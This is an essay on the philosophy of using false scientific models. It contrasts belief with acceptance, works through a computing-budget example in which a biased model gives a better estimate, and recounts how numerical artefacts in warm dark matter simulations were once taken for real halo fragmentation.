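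Another philosopher, Paul Teller, doubts that such wholehearted acceptance differs from belief. Van Fraassen answers that someone who realises that one claim could be true while another is false can believe the first without believing the second. Good reasons for acceptance also differ from good reasons for belief. The comfort of believing in angels doesn't make angels more likely to exist, so it is a bad reason to believe in them. A theory's simplicity likewise doesn't make the theory more likely to be true, so it is a good reason to work with the theory but not to believe it.

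The distinction between belief and acceptance is easier to defend for models known to be false than for the theories van Fraassen had in mind. If a theory is empirically adequate, people who believe it and people who merely accept it expect the same observations, so Teller can fairly ask what the difference amounts to. Their expectations can differ when the formula v = gt is applied to a body falling through a thin medium. Someone who believed there was no medium would expect a speed of 1,962 metres per second after 200 seconds, while someone who accepted the formula only for the first few seconds would use a different formula for that time.

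The same example shows that van Fraassen asks too much of a useful model, because the formula is badly wrong about a speed that anyone could measure. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2017), in *What's so special about empirical adequacy?*, argue that a theory can do many jobs well while getting most of its observable consequences wrong. They compare insisting on more to buying a Swiss Army knife to cut bread. They prefer accounts that tie acceptance to a purpose. In one of these, from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, accepting p means having "a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating that p" when deciding what to do or think in a particular context.

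For Cohen, belief is an involuntary disposition to feel that something is true, and it comes in degrees. Acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, and people who accept some premises also accept whatever they can see follows from them. Acceptance of a false model must therefore be restricted to a context. Anyone who accepted v = gt without limit would have to accept the 1,962 metres per second too.

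Acceptance still requires some belief. As van Fraassen says, nobody can coherently adopt a theory as a practical guide while disbelieving that it is reliable. A competent user believes a claim about the model, such as "for the first two seconds, this formula gives the body's speed to within about 1%". That claim is true even though the formula ignores the medium. In 1988, the philosopher Ronald Giere similarly described a scientific hypothesis as the claim that a real system is similar to a model "in indicated respects and degrees" (quoted in Lloyd 2022, *Understanding Model Confirmation in Climate Modeling*). Parker proposes testing the same kind of claim, that a model is adequate for a purpose.

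The claim is useful only if it includes a quantity, a range of conditions and an error. It often depends on a second false model. The 1% comes from comparing the vacuum formula with the drag formula, which is also inexact. This is not a problem if the second model is much more accurate than the first. If the two formulas differ by 1% and the drag formula is wrong by at most 0.1%, the vacuum formula is wrong by at most about 1.1%. A user can therefore have a true belief about a model's error without knowing the exact answer. But if the stated error is too small or the range too wide, the user believes something false.

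### When the worse model gives the better answer

When computing time is limited, even someone who cares only about truth can have a reason to prefer the less accurate model. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 units of computing time to estimate the average load that wind gusts put on a bridge. Loads vary from gust to gust with a standard deviation of 10. An accurate model takes 100 units per gust and is right on average. A crude model takes 1 unit per gust and gives loads with the same spread, but they are too high by 1 on average.

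The engineer can run the accurate model ten times, and the average of ten runs has a typical error of 10/√10, or 3.2. The crude model allows a thousand runs. Chance then contributes an error of only 10/√1000, or 0.32, and combining this with the bias of 1 gives

√(1² + 0.32²) ≈ 1.05.

The crude model is worse at every single gust, yet it gives an answer about three times as accurate. In general, for a model with bias b, spread s and cost c per run, a budget of B gives a typical error of

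√(b² + s²c/B).

More computing time shrinks only the second term. Above a budget of 9,900 units, the accurate model has the smaller error. With a million units its error is 0.1, while the crude model's is still 1. The engineer can choose well without knowing the crude model's bias exactly. With 1,000 units, knowing that the bias is below about 3.1 is enough.

Using both models can be better still. Suppose the difference between their answers for the same gust has a standard deviation of only 1 across gusts. The engineer could run both models on five gusts, using 505 units, to estimate the crude model's bias, then use the other 495 units to run the crude model alone. Subtracting the estimated bias from the average of those crude-only runs leaves a typical error of √(1/5 + 100/495), or about 0.63.

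The engineer wants a true belief about the average load, and with this budget the false model is the best way to get one, so using it is consistent with wanting the truth.

### Useful falsehoods outside physics

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning well, have debated whether people should use falsehoods in everyday life too. *In praise of fake frameworks*, a post by Valentine, defends thinking about the world in terms that are "probably or obviously wrong in some important way". One example is the division of people into introverts and extroverts. The traits tend to go together, but people probably don't fall into two separate groups. Valentine suggests assuming that the division is fake and reasoning with it anyway, because it may draw on things we know about people but can't put into words. Valentine also suggests keeping the conclusions in a mental "sandbox" to protect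 our other beliefs.

Valentine's other main example is from aikido, a martial art in which teachers told students to "extend ki", a supposed energy. The instruction made no sense in terms of physics, but it helped Valentine learn the movements, and an explanation based on body mechanics came more than a decade later. Valentine describes the skill as actually believing a framework while using it but never taking it seriously, and admits it is an open question how to do this without damaging one's other beliefs.

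In *Don't Believe Wrong Things* (2018), Jacob Falkovich distinguishes using a false model from adopting a false belief for its benefits. Falkovich judges a model relative to a question. The flat Earth was a good model until someone asked whether a ship that kept sailing west would come home from the east. Falkovich thinks fake frameworks are valuable for *un-believing*, or noticing that one's usual way of seeing people is also an interpretation. Someone tempted to convert to a religion for friendship and meaning, however, needs good judgement to tell whether the belief or the community provides them. Falkovich argues that converting would weaken that judgement, making it harder to tell whether adopting other false beliefs for their benefits would be worthwhile.

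Five years earlier, the programmer David MacIver's *Notes on instrumentalist reasoning* had described a practice very close to Cohen's acceptance. MacIver prefers useful beliefs to true ones, but says that in practice this means asking different questions rather than giving false answers. MacIver knows that friends sometimes lie, but usually refuses to ask whether a friend is lying, because the question would cause constant worry and the evidence would seldom settle it. When the evidence becomes too strong, MacIver stops assuming the friend is honest. In another example, people in danger can survive only if an unlikely possibility is true, so they should plan as if it were. This doesn't require a false belief either, since someone who correctly put the chance of escape at 10% would choose the same plan.

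In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter proposes more generally that when people seem to have moral or practical reasons to believe something against the evidence, these may be reasons to accept it rather than believe it. This fits MacIver's examples well, but less so cases where the benefit is supposed to come from the believing itself, as with religious comfort.

None of the physics examples is of that kind. A solver gives the same numbers whether or not its user thinks that air exists only at grid points, so believing this would not make the solver more accurate. The physics cases therefore support using false models, but not believing them. Even teaching with ki may not require belief. Valentine reports in a later comment that students still learn the movements better from talk of ki than from talk of body mechanics, even when they are told beforehand that it is "just a framework".

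These physics examples are also a weak guide to when using a falsehood is safe, because physicists can usually check the error against something better, such as a finer grid or a measurement. An aikido student can similarly see whether a throw works, and the user of a neural network can test its output. MacIver's rule about friends works by avoiding the check, so MacIver has little chance of learning how often it misleads. Physicists predicting the climate of 2080 also have little chance to check their error, so they have less reason to be confident that they are merely accepting a model within its limits.

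### An artefact taken for a discovery

Falkovich warns that people remember a claim after forgetting where it came from, even if the source presented it as false. The limits of a model can get lost in the same way. Simulations of *dark matter*, the invisible matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, are a well-documented case. Programmers represent dark matter with particles far heavier than any real ones. Each particle in the Millennium Simulation of 2005 had the mass of about a billion Suns, though nobody thinks dark matter comes in such lumps.

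If dark matter is "hot" or "warm", its real particles moved fast enough in the early universe to smooth out small irregularities. Matter then collapses first into large sheets and threads, and there should be few small *haloes* (clumps held together by their own gravity). In 2001, Bode, Ostriker and Turok reported in *Halo Formation in Warm Dark Matter Models* that the small haloes in their simulations formed when these larger structures broke up.

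They had reasons to find this plausible. Another paper from about the same time, *Formation and structure of halos in a warm dark matter cosmology*, notes that theorists expected small objects to form by fragmentation. The standard theory, in which dark matter is cold, predicted about 500 satellites above a certain mass around a galaxy like ours, but astronomers had found 11. The result also seemed to help with this discrepancy, because with warm dark matter the number, positions and ages of the small haloes agreed better with observations of dwarf galaxies.

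Two years later, in *Top-Down Fragmentation of a Warm Dark Matter Filament*, Knebe, Devriendt and colleagues simulated a single filament with particles 64 times lighter than in their previous run. They argued that the fragmentation was not a numerical artefact. At the same resolution, new haloes in the warm filament reached larger masses than those in a cold one, and the masses in the warm filament were close to a theoretical estimate for gravitational collapse.

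*Discreteness Effects in Simulations of Hot/Warm Dark Matter* (Wang and White, 2007) showed that such clumps were artefacts. Wang and White simulated the same hot universe with different numbers of particles. Each eightfold increase halved the distance between particles and roughly halved the distance between clumps, but the spacing of physical clumps should not depend on the number of particles simulated. Researchers had known for 20 years that starting the particles on a regular grid could produce evenly spaced clumps, so Wang and White also used an irregular starting arrangement, called a glass. The clumps were still evenly spaced. When they squeezed a uniform glass of 160 × 160 × 160 particles into a straight filament, it broke into about 160 clumps. Separate particles always leave some unevenness at the scale of their spacing, and gravity magnifies it very quickly once a filament has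 collapsed.

They estimated the mass below which false haloes dominate as

M = 10.1 ρd/k²,

where ρ is the average density of the universe, d the distance between particles and k a number set by the smoothing. Since d shrinks only as the cube root of the number of particles, reaching haloes a tenth as massive takes a thousand times as many particles, not ten times as many.

The mistake in 2001 and 2003 was the researchers' belief that the simulations were reliable for haloes this small. Agreement with observed dwarf galaxies made the result more attractive but could not correct that belief. Comparing runs with different numbers of particles corrected it.

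The astronomer Adrian Melott thought the problem was much wider. *Comment on 'Discreteness Effects in Simulations of Hot/Warm Dark Matter'* (Melott 2007) called it a "seldom acknowledged" limitation that also affects cold dark matter. According to Melott, researchers often gave their resolution as the distance below which the program weakens gravity between particles, and reported results at scales where the simulation could not be trusted. That distance can be much smaller than the spacing between the particles. Knebe and colleagues had cited a 1982 simulation by Melott as evidence of real fragmentation, although Melott had demonstrated spurious fragmentation in 1990.

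Researchers could keep using the method. The review *Large-scale dark matter simulations* (2021) describes it as reliable for haloes above the masses at which artificial fragments dominate. In *Phase-space simulations of prompt cusps* (2023), Ondaro-Mallea, Angulo and colleagues compared it with a method that avoids artificial clumps by spreading the mass over a continuous sheet until a halo forms. With both methods, the first haloes quickly developed very dense centres. But artificial clumps present just before the collapse could make the density profile less steep in the innermost region, so the team advises leaving that region out of the analysis.

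*Tidal adaptive softening and artificial fragmentation in cosmological simulations* (2025) found that better starting conditions and a newer way of weakening gravity at short range did not remove the clumps. Researchers therefore look for false haloes and delete them. *Buried but not destroyed* (2025) describes a method based on Wang and White's mass limit as still widely used. *Fuzzy Dark Matter Halo Mass Functions at Cosmic Dawn* (2026) traced each halo back to the region its matter came from, and discarded haloes whose original regions had the wrong shape or failed to match between runs with 512³ and 1,024³ particles.
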